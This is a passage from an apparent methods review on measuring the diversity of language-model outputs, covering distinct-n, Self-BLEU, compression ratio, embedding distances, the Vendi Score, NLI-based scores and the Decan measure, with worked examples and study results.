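Controlling length before scoring is safer. Researchers can choose tasks with a natural length limit, such as summaries, or ask every model for the same number of words. They can also cut all outputs to the same length, but this would remove the endings of stories.

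Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether length explained their results, and found that tasks with similar average lengths had very different diversity. Grade-school mathematics answers averaged 137 words and an embedding distance of 0.128, while answers to questions about common misconceptions averaged 142 words and a distance of 0.262. Length therefore doesn't explain the differences between tasks. But because these averages pool all the models, we can't tell from them whether length affects the gap between a base model and an aligned model on the same task.

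### Reasoning traces

Many aligned models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed these traces before scoring, so their results describe only the final answers. This makes sense if users read only the answer, and it stops a long trace from dominating the score. However, two traces may reach the same answer by different methods, so removing them is a drawback when a study aims to measure variety in methods.

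The language of a reasoning trace can affect the diversity score even when researchers remove the trace before scoring. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the language in which the model reasoned and drew 15 outputs at each of several temperatures. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much diversity as reasoning only in English at 2.0.

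### Filtering for quality

Because errors can count as variety, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking that texts meet a basic quality standard before scoring how much they vary in meaning. A count of distinct answers doesn't measure how many are good. In Wang and colleagues' test, the base model gave three times as many distinct answers as the aligned one, but its average score from a reward model was 1.28, against 7.62 for the aligned model.

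Shypula and colleagues combine the two in a measure called *effective semantic diversity*:

$$D=\frac{\text{number of distinct kinds among the valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs drawn}}$$

For code, an output is valid if it runs without error and returns a result for every test input. Two programs are the same kind if they return identical results on all the tests, even if their code differs. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and those 20 behave in 8 different ways, D is 8/32, or 0.25.

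The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) at different stages of training. Most of the tuned versions came from Tülu, a family of models with separate releases for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the base model and prompt style the same within each comparison, and each model generated 32 programs per prompt.

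The table compares SFT models with preference-tuned models (DPO and reinforcement learning combined) using Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction count as large. For valid programs alone, the behaviour row uses the chance that two programs differ, because the number of valid programs varies between models.

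| Property of the programs | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is valid | +0.97 | n/a |
| Variety of behaviour (effective semantic diversity in the first column) | +0.77 | −1.31 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | −0.05 |
| Variety of code structure | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −1.39 |

The preference-tuned models' programs were more alike in wording, structure and embeddings than the SFT models' programs, but they included a larger number of distinct valid behaviours because many more of them worked. Their valid programs duplicated one another more often, but there were enough of them to outweigh the duplication. Among valid programs, the gap in wording nearly disappears, which suggests that much of the SFT models' extra variety in wording came from broken code.

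Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. It raised effective semantic diversity over SFT by 2.49 standard deviations, although this estimate comes from only nine pairings of three models with three prompt styles. The gain from DPO was 0.39 and could easily be due to chance.

The evidence from stories supports the claim less well than the evidence from code. Stories can't be sorted by running them, as programs can, so Shypula and colleagues used a language model to rate their quality and similarity from 0 to 1. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying the two quality ratings together and then by one minus the similarity. The statistical tests show large gains from preference tuning, but in the published average scores, the DPO model beat its SFT counterpart in only six of twelve comparisons.

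Even for code, the standard of validity is low. A program that always returns 1 and one that always returns 2 would count as two distinct valid outputs. The measure shows that a model can write working programs that behave differently, but not that the programs are useful.

### What a filter can hide

A filtered score can rise while the good outputs become more alike. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all 8 behave differently, so D is 0.25. After further training, all 32 are valid but they fall into 12 equally common kinds of behaviour, so D rises to 0.375. But a sample of eight valid programs from the new model would show only about six kinds of behaviour, compared with eight from the old model.

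Which figure matters depends on how much work it takes to reject bad outputs. Someone who can test programs automatically could draw more samples from the old model and discard the failures, while a person who has to read every draft would probably prefer the new model.

Multiplying quality by dissimilarity can also hide the difference between two models. Two excellent but similar stories, each rated 0.9 for quality and with a similarity of 0.6, score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. Two mediocre but very different stories, each rated 0.6 and with a similarity of 0.1, score 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, which is also 0.324. The quality judge may also be biased towards familiar text, which would penalise good but unusual stories. Human ratings don't fully separate quality from variety either, because the quality of the stories affects how people rate their variety.

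The best reply to these objections is to report diversity with and without the filter, along with the share of outputs that passed. Karouzos and colleagues do this for Olmo 3 and find that the proportions of errors and correct answers among the lost outputs vary by task.

Filtering also makes sample sizes unequal again. On grade-school mathematics, the Olmo 3 base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, while the tuned models gave up to 15. A Vendi Score computed only on correct answers therefore has a much lower maximum for the base model. Prompts with fewer than two correct answers have no pairs to compare and drop out, which can leave a weaker model with an easier set of prompts. A fairer comparison would use only prompts on which both models have enough valid outputs, and score the same number of outputs from each model.

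### What to report

Another team should be able to reproduce a diversity score from the published description. The table lists what that description needs to contain.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Their source, number and exact wording, and why each allows several good answers |
| Models | Exact versions, and the chat template or examples given to each |
| Outputs | How many per prompt, and whether each came from a separate run |
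| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, any other cut-off and the maximum length; whether the settings are matched or recommended |
| Text scored | Whether it includes the reasoning trace, the language of the trace, and any shortening |
| Length | The average for each model and task, and any correction |
| Quality filter | The rule or judge, the share of outputs that passed, and scores with and without the filter |
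| Filtered samples | How many outputs remain per prompt, and which prompts dropped out |
| Measure | The formula, and the version of any embedding model or language-model judge |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, such as the one Sumita and colleagues obtained by resampling their 500 prompts 10,000 times |

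## Measuring variety in wording

Variety in wording is the easiest kind to measure. A program can count repeated words and phrases quickly, without a neural network, and a person can check the result by hand. Most measures count *n-grams*, which are sequences of *n* words. For example, "The film was dull" contains three *bigrams*, or two-word sequences: "the film", "film was" and "was dull".

### Distinct-n and its correction for length

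*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced what became the standard measure, in response to chatbots that kept falling back on stock replies. One model trained on film dialogue gave one of just four replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", 32% of the time. In its usual modern form, the measure is

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

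The 2015 version divided by the number of words instead, so its bigram scores are slightly lower.

Distinct-2 can be higher for one idea reworded than for several different ideas. Suppose a model gives three opinions of a film: "the film was dull", "that movie bored me" and "nothing happened on screen". These all make the same point, but all nine bigrams are different, so distinct-2 is 1.0. Another model suggests three characters for a story: "the hero is a doctor", "the hero is a thief" and "the hero is a ghost". The characters are different, but "the hero", "hero is" and "is a" each occur three times, so only six of the 12 bigrams are different and distinct-2 is 0.5. If the second model suggested ten different heroes using the same sentence pattern, its score would fall to 13/40, or about 0.33.

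Distinct-n also favours short texts. The 2015 paper divided the number of different n-grams by text length because a raw count would favour long texts, but the division overcorrects. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to research on children's speech in the 1940s, where the same ratio fell as a child said more. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2024) reviews more than a century of work on text length and concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

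Liu and colleagues also proposed the length correction that Karouzos and colleagues use, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). Ideally, its denominator would be the expected number of different words in a text of the same length and word frequencies. That is hard to compute, so the formula treats all V words in the vocabulary as equally likely.

To test EAD, Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the variety of replies from ten dialogue methods. On everyday conversations, the correlation with the ratings was 0.67 for distinct-1 and 0.70 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.56 and 0.60. These gains are small and come from only ten methods. Excluding one unusually varied method lowers the correlations on everyday conversations to about 0.34 and 0.40. On Twitter posts, EAD still fell as length increased, so Liu and colleagues advise checking how it behaves on a model's training data before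 using it.

### Overlap, entropy and compression

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the outputs in a set overlap. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, based it on BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each output s with all the other outputs in the set S and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}\left(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}\right)$$

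A higher Self-BLEU score means less variety. In the hero example, each answer shares four of its five words with the others, three of its four bigrams, two of its three three-word sequences and one of its two four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four shares, which is about 0.67. The film opinions share no words and score 0. Self-BLEU is slow on large sets because its running time grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes.

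*N-gram entropy* accounts for how often each n-gram occurs. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) motivates it with two 100-word texts that each use only two different words. In the first, each word occurs 50 times. In the second, one word occurs 99 times and the other once. Both texts have a distinct-1 of 0.02, but their entropy, calculated from each n-gram's share of the total, is 0.69 for the even text and 0.06 for the uneven one. These values correspond to effective numbers of 2 and 1.06. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of n-grams, so longer texts have a higher ceiling and tend to score higher.

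The *compression ratio* uses an ordinary file compressor, usually gzip, which saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy. The program joins all the outputs into one file and computes

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means less variety. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, instead describes lower values as more repetitive, which would be true of the inverse ratio. The order of the texts can affect the result, because gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, and misses repetition across greater distances.

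| Measure | Film opinions (one idea) | Heroes (three ideas) | More variety means | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Higher score | Favours short texts |
| EAD for bigrams (V = 5,000) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Higher score | Smaller, but not always removed |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.67 | Lower score | Weak in the summaries discussed below |
| Bigram entropy | 2.20 | 1.66 | Higher score | Favours long texts |
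| Compression ratio | Too short to be meaningful | Too short to be meaningful | Lower score | Favours short texts |

All four measures that work on such short texts rate the film opinions as more varied.

### How far the scores agree

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared these and related scores on news summaries by six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers took 500 articles from each of two news collections and scored one summary per article, so the results describe variety across prompts.

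The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other n-gram scores but only weakly with Self-BLEU. *Self-repetition*, which counts how many other outputs contain each four-word sequence in a text, correlated moderately with the rest. Scores based on the ratio of different words to all words correlated strongly with length, while Self-BLEU hardly did. However, most Self-BLEU scores were between 0 and 0.002, and this narrow range limits how strongly they can correlate with other measures.

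To control for length, the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article. The table shows some of the compression ratios for CNN/Daily Mail, one of the collections.

| Source | Average words | Ratio for full text | Ratio after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
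| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |

The journalists' articles look more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries before the texts are cut, but slightly less repetitive afterwards. Llama 2 also overtakes StableLM as the most repetitive model after cutting, possibly because cutting keeps the openings, where stock phrases are common. Cutting texts can therefore introduce its own bias.

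The scores are easier to interpret when the texts have similar lengths. In the second collection, summaries by the model Flan-T5 and by journalists both averaged 21 words, but their compression ratios were 2.67 and 2.28, respectively. In another comparison, people wrote essays either alone or with help from one of two language models, and the average length in each group was between 370 and 375 words. The essays written alone were the most varied on every score.

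The researchers recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, along with the average length. They also recommend compressing the sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which reveals repeated sentence patterns even when the words change. The resulting score showed the most differences between human and model summaries. They consider cutting texts to a common length impractical for a public leaderboard, because a new, shorter entry would mean recalculating every score. A fixed limit avoids this. *SPA* discarded texts under 100 words and cut the rest to 100.

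The study shows which scores are redundant, but it collected no human ratings. Several n-gram scores can agree with each other without matching readers' judgements.

### Vocabulary, grammar and meaning

A model can gain variety in one respect while losing it in another. In December 2024, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* reported separate scores for three kinds of variety in the outputs of six model families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The models had around 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

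*Lexical diversity* was the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3. The researchers calculated each from a random sample of 40,000 n-grams, so that models with longer outputs were not at a disadvantage. For *syntactic diversity*, a program mapped the grammatical links between the words in each sentence as a tree, and the score was the average distance between trees. *Semantic diversity* was the average distance between sentence embeddings. Across five tasks, from translation to story writing, lexical diversity was almost uncorrelated with syntactic diversity (0.13) and semantic diversity (−0.14). Syntactic and semantic diversity had a correlation of 0.55.

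In story writing, the instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity than their base models but lower syntactic and semantic diversity. A researcher who reported only distinct-n would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied. Kirk and colleagues had found lower lexical diversity after RLHF, and the 2024 team attributes the disagreement to the different tasks. Both results concern variety across prompts, since the 2024 study scored one output per prompt.

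The team also compared sentence structures in human and model stories. Over 99% of each model's structures resembled one that people had used. But only 35% of the human structures resembled one from Llama, and 75% resembled one from Qwen, the best model. The models' grammar was plausible, but they used a narrower range of structures than people did. They overused patterns such as a possessive followed by a noun and an adjective ("her voice soft").

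Variety of wording within a text is separate from variety across texts. If a model produced the same richly worded text ten times, every copy would get the same high score for lexical diversity. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 model texts with 240 human ones using a measure that averages the variety of words over short stretches of text. The model texts scored higher, 43.0 against 38.5. They were also longer, but the averaging makes it unlikely that length explains the gap.

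### Repeated phrases, templates and names

Wording measures are most useful when repetition is the problem. Distinct-n and the compression ratio detect near-identical outputs, self-repetition finds stock phrases, and part-of-speech patterns reveal templates. In fiction, a character's name is one of the most recognisable signs that a language model wrote the text.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. The names Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register. The researchers measured repetition by collision probability, here the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name.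 The average was 7.3%, about the same as drawing from 14 equally common names.

The researchers then asked the models for less clichéd names, which had no reliable effect. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid cut the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but other names took their place. Gemma, for instance, called 44 characters Hemlock. In the English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in official records also fell from 52% to 20%.

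In the most effective method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names. A program rejected any set containing a name that had already become too common. This lowered the chance of a match by 95%, to 0.4%. Most of the reduction came from requesting several sets, which lowered the chance by 89% even without any rejections.

Throughout these changes, distinct-2 stayed within 0.008 of its original value. A name makes up only a few of the hundreds of words in a story, so repeated names barely change a score for the whole text. To measure this repetition, researchers have to extract the names and count them separately. The same approach would fix the hero example, where ignoring the shared words "the hero is a" leaves three different answers.

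Opening phrases can also be used to measure variety in wording. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the first four words of each story and found that one model used the same opening in 22% of its stories. People reviewed 80 of the most repeated sentence openings in English and Spanish and judged 94% to be clichés. Most of the others were conventions such as "once upon a time".

Evidence that readers prefer the more varied names is weaker. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. They found the names from the most effective method more natural than the original ones in six comparisons and less natural in two, with four ties, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers also saw only two stories at a time, so the test couldn't measure how they react to seeing the same name repeatedly.

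## Measuring variety in meaning with embeddings and model probabilities

A model's outputs can become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with a version trained to reason before answering. The length-corrected wording score (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance between story embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring variety in meaning requires a model of what texts mean, so the score depends on what that model has learned. Most researchers use an embedding model. Others use a classifier that detects contradictions, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to the outputs.

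### Average distance between embeddings

The most common score is *mean pairwise cosine distance*, the average over all pairs of one minus their cosine similarity:

$$\text{mean distance}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right]$$

Here n is the number of texts in the output set and eᵢ is the embedding of text i. A set of 16 outputs has 120 pairs. Researchers sometimes remove part of each text before computing the embeddings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) deliberately varied the first token of each answer, so it deleted that token and scored only the rest.

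An average does not reflect how the distances are arranged. Suppose four stories vary in setting and ending, and the distance between two stories is 0 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one, and 1 if they share neither. In one set, two hospital stories end happily and two ship stories end sadly. In another, each setting appears once with each ending. The mean distance is 0.67 for both sets, although the first contains only two different stories and the second contains four.

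The mean distance also rises more slowly as variety grows. When many outputs are spread evenly over completely different kinds, it is about 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling adds half as much as the previous one.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. A program puts the similarities of all pairs in a table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues λ:

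$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, these directions are the different kinds of text, and the eigenvalues are each kind's share of the set. The first set of stories has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a Vendi Score of 2. The set with all four combinations has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and a score of 2.83. Sets with 2, 4 and 8 equally common and completely different kinds of text have scores of 2, 4 and 8, respectively.

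K usually holds cosine similarities between embeddings, but researchers can use any similarity function that never produces negative eigenvalues. Someone interested only in plots could set the similarity to 1 for two stories with the same plot and 0 otherwise. The score is easy to apply because it needs no reference texts, but it doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting it alongside a quality measure.

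### Four texts with two ideas

Suppose four texts express two ideas, with two texts for each. The similarity is 0.9 between texts that share an idea and 0.1 between texts that don't:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.1&0.1\\0.9&1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&1&0.9\\0.1&0.1&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0.1 and four have a distance of 0.9, so the mean distance is 3.8/6, or 0.63. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.525, 0.425, 0.025 and 0.025. Their entropy is 0.886, which gives a Vendi Score of 2.43. The score is above 2 because the two versions of each idea are not quite identical.

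Now suppose the four texts express the same ideas as before but all answer the same prompt, and the shared topic and vocabulary raise the similarity between texts with different ideas to 0.6. The mean distance falls to 0.30. The eigenvalues become 0.775, 0.175, 0.025 and 0.025, and the Vendi Score falls to 1.99.

The new Vendi Score looks right only because two errors cancel out. The shared prompt lowers the score, and the rewording raises it. If the two versions of each idea were identical, the score would be 1.65.

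| Four texts expressing | Mean distance (0.1 between ideas) | Vendi Score (0.1 between ideas) | Mean distance (0.6 between ideas) | Vendi Score (0.6 between ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| Two ideas, two texts each | 0.63 | 2.43 | 0.30 | 1.99 |
| Four ideas | 0.90 | 3.94 | 0.40 | 2.56 |

With the shared prompt, four different ideas score barely higher than two ideas did without it. Both measures still rank the sets correctly, so they can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but their scores are not counts of ideas.

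A similarity of 0.6 between different ideas is realistic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 between different ideas answering the same prompt and about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. The average of 0.82 within prompts in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) should be read against these figures.

The Vendi Score can fall when two texts move apart. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) proposes that a diversity score should rise if one distance grows and the others stay the same, and proves that the Vendi Score sometimes breaks this rule. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives a case with three points. For instance, suppose text A has a similarity of 0.8 to both B and C. If the similarity between B and C drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the mean distance rises from 0.33 to 0.37, but the Vendi Score falls from 1.79 to 1.75. This happens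 because A's embedding has become almost exactly a combination of the other two, so it adds very little. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few hundredths between two models.

### Giving more weight to rare or common outputs

In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024), the score becomes a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

$$\text{VS}_q=\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

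The ordinary Vendi Score is the limit as q approaches 1. Lowering q gives rare outputs more weight relative to common ones. As q goes to infinity, the score approaches one divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the texts fall into completely different kinds, the score at q = 2 is one divided by the collision probability.

| Order q | Nine identical texts and one different text | Two ideas with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 |
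|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 2.19 |
| Infinity | 1.11 | 1.90 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. They based this advice on image generators. For text, a low order overstates variety in meaning, because rewording also produces small eigenvalues. At q = 0.5, the two ideas in the example already count as almost three.

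### Testing the formulas on known differences

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered the topics, or how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked five sets in the right order. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the rank correlation averaged 0.77 for the Vendi Score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both on all three properties, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

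But Graph Entropy would be a poor replacement when the output set is small. For each text, it divides the distances to the other texts by their total and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. The score is the sum of these entropies, and it depends only on relative distances, so four paraphrases that are all 0.1 apart get the same score as four unrelated ideas that are all 0.9 apart. In the two-idea example, Graph Entropy rises from 3.45 to 3.86 when the shared prompt brings the ideas closer together.

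The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because every set covered at least ten topics. It shows which measures track the spread of topics in a large collection, but sixteen answers to one question usually share a topic, and the differences that matter between them are finer. The benchmark also had no human ratings of diversity, and about 18% of the sentences in a manual check had no clear connection to their assigned topic.

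### Choosing the embedding

The choice of embedding model can matter as much as the formula. Developers optimised MiniLM to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Two larger models that Su and colleagues tried, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5, are optimised for search. Optimising for search can place all good answers close to their question, and therefore close to each other, even if they say different things.

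Su and colleagues repeated their test with each embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected both the number and the evenness of topics poorly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5, it detected evenness well but not the number of topics. They also tried a style embedding, which represents how a text is written regardless of its content. As expected, no formula could recover the variety of topics from it. Measuring variety in style would require that kind of model.

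In a general-purpose embedding, a shared topic can outweigh most other differences between two texts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes two answers to a question about linear graphs. Both explain that such a graph is a path, but their definitions are incompatible. Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.852. Three people rated the similarity of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. This is one pair, chosen to illustrate the problem, and the ratings for meaning ranged from 2 to 4. Still, it shows that texts can have a high cosine similarity despite differences that readers find obvious.

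Wording affects embeddings too. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) tried to use embeddings to measure how much the opinions in a reasoning trace differed, but abandoned the score because it was sensitive to word choice and missed differences in meaning.

A more specialised embedding doesn't necessarily help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance could distinguish different approaches to mathematics problems. It compared two general-purpose embeddings with two designed for code, and all four did badly once the differences went beyond coarse changes in the text.

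In some comparisons, changing the embedding has little effect on the results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used nearly 190,000 responses to measure the distances between 703 pairs of models. Three embedding models ranked the pairs similarly, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* also reports that its main statistical relationship stayed positive when the researchers changed the short instruction placed before each text.

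Agreement between embeddings shows that a result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, but several embeddings can share a weakness, as the mathematics test illustrates. A mean distance and a Vendi Score computed from the same embedding also share its weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence.

A more direct check is to collect both paraphrases and different answers to the same prompts, have people confirm which are which, and see whether the embedding separates the two groups. If it doesn't, changing the formula won't help. Researchers should also check the embedding model's length limit. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the embedding, so two long stories that differ only in their endings could get identical embeddings.

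### Asking whether outputs contradict one another

A *natural language inference* (NLI) classifier predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses these predictions to score diversity. It compares every pair of responses in both directions, because "I have a brown dog" entails "I have a dog" but not the reverse. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and each neutral result adds nothing.

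Three people might say of a film "it was dull", "it bored me" and "it was thrilling". If the classifier judges that the first two entail each other, they contribute −2. Each of them contradicts the third in both directions, which adds 4, so the total is 2. If a fourth person writes "the lead actor is Danish", the total stays at 2, because the remark is neutral towards the other three. The score therefore does not rise when a response changes the subject, although someone asking for story ideas may want that kind of variety.

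In a second version, the program adds or subtracts the classifier's probability for the chosen label instead of a full point. Stasaski and Hearst tested both versions on sets of five replies to a conversation. Crowd workers had written the replies with varied wording, so the sets differed mainly in meaning. The correlation with people's diversity ratings was 0.63 for the simple version and 0.64 for the probability version. For replies that a model had sampled at different temperatures, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.41.

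Most of the useful information seems to come from entailment. On the human-written replies, the number of entailments alone correlated with the ratings at −0.65, as strongly as either full score, while the number of contradictions correlated at only 0.46. The classifier may mainly be detecting repeated meaning.

Outputs can also contradict one another because the model expresses different views on a question people disagree about, or because it is sometimes wrong about a question that has a correct answer. On prompts about contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had lost 78% of its embedding distance after training, but its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

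Their mathematics results show how errors can raise the NLI score. When they made the same model answer without its reasoning trace, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on grade-school problems and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. Embedding distance didn't change, while accuracy dropped by 18% and 28%. They attribute the higher scores to a greater variety of wrong answers. For questions with a known answer, researchers can exclude such errors by scoring only the correct outputs. For contested questions, someone has to read the contradicting answers and judge whether each is a coherent position.

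### Surprise after reading the other outputs

If outputs repeat one another, the next one should be easier for a language model to predict once it has processed some of the others. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses this idea in a measure called Decan. Decan is based on *surprise*, which is −log₂ of the probability a model assigns to a text, so a text with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Dividing surprise by the text's length in bytes (about one per letter in English) makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

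The calculation uses a base model θ as the scorer. The program gives it the prompt p followed by all n outputs and records the surprise of the last one, r_n. It repeats this for many random orders and averages the results:

$$a_n=\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{-\log_2\theta(r_n\mid r_1,\ldots,r_{n-1},p)}{\text{bytes in }r_n}\right]$$

Random characters would score very high on aₙ, because nothing makes them predictable. The program therefore also computes hᵢ, the surprise per byte of each output given only the prompt, and uses it to define a coherence term C:

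$$C=2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i},\qquad D=C\times a_n$$

D, the Decan score, can be computed without an embedding model, reference texts or human labels. Because the scorer receives all the earlier outputs together, it can also detect patterns that aren't visible in any single pair. Khoriaty and colleagues chose a base model because an aligned scorer might give systematically higher probabilities to text that fits its own training.

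They tried the measure on artificial sets of ten responses, using Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer.

| Type of set | Coherence C | Remaining surprise aₙ | Decan score D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Different coherent formats, such as a recipe and a poem | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Different formats with scrambled words | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
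| A mixture of coherent and incoherent texts | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The coherent formats scored about twice as high as the paraphrases, as intended, but the scrambled texts and the mixture scored even higher. The coherence term excludes pure noise but not partly broken text, so Decan needs a separate quality check.

Khoriaty and colleagues then tested Decan on human-written sets, including those in the McDiv benchmark, which are labelled as high or low diversity. They compared it with cosine similarity between embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a widely used sentence-embedding model. On Decan's best task, the best possible cut-off classified 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for the embeddings. Decan scored lower than the embeddings on all nine tasks, by 3 to 17 percentage points. These results may still overstate Decan's accuracy, because the researchers chose the formula after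 seeing how it performed on the benchmark. In a preliminary test, using a larger scorer didn't close the gap.

Part of the difficulty comes from paraphrases that are surprising. To make the low-diversity sets, crowd workers chose one of their own story endings and reworded it five times. They tended to choose specific or dramatic endings. One set consists of versions of "He scored winner", and its first response had a surprise of 1.78 bits per byte. The first response in one high-diversity set, about a restaurant owner who fires a cook, had 0.78.

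Suppose the other paraphrases halve the surprise of the basketball ending, to 0.89, while the other restaurant endings lower the surprise of the cook's dismissal only slightly, to 0.70. Then aₙ would be higher for the repetitive basketball set. If each set's other responses are about as surprising as its first, C is about 0.29 for the basketball endings and 0.58 for the restaurant endings. The Decan scores are 0.26 and 0.41, which correctly rank the restaurant endings as more diverse. But C corrects the ranking by penalising unusual text, so it would also penalise five original, unrelated endings.

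The benchmark results suggest that this happens in practice. On a subset of the story endings for which distinct-n was uninformative, aₙ alone classified 56% of the sets correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance. The full Decan score reached 63% and C alone 64%, although C is calculated without comparing outputs with one another.

The same formula complicates comparisons between base and aligned models. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer, the average Decan score of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. The researchers cut all responses to a prompt to the same length. EAD and Sentence-BERT showed a similar decline. But plainer prose can lower the Decan score even if the outputs don't become more repetitive. Suppose two sets contain unrelated outputs, so that reading the others doesn't help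 predict an output and aₙ equals the surprise of an output on its own. If that surprise is 1.2 bits per byte in one set and 0.6 in the other, the scores are 0.52 and 0.40.

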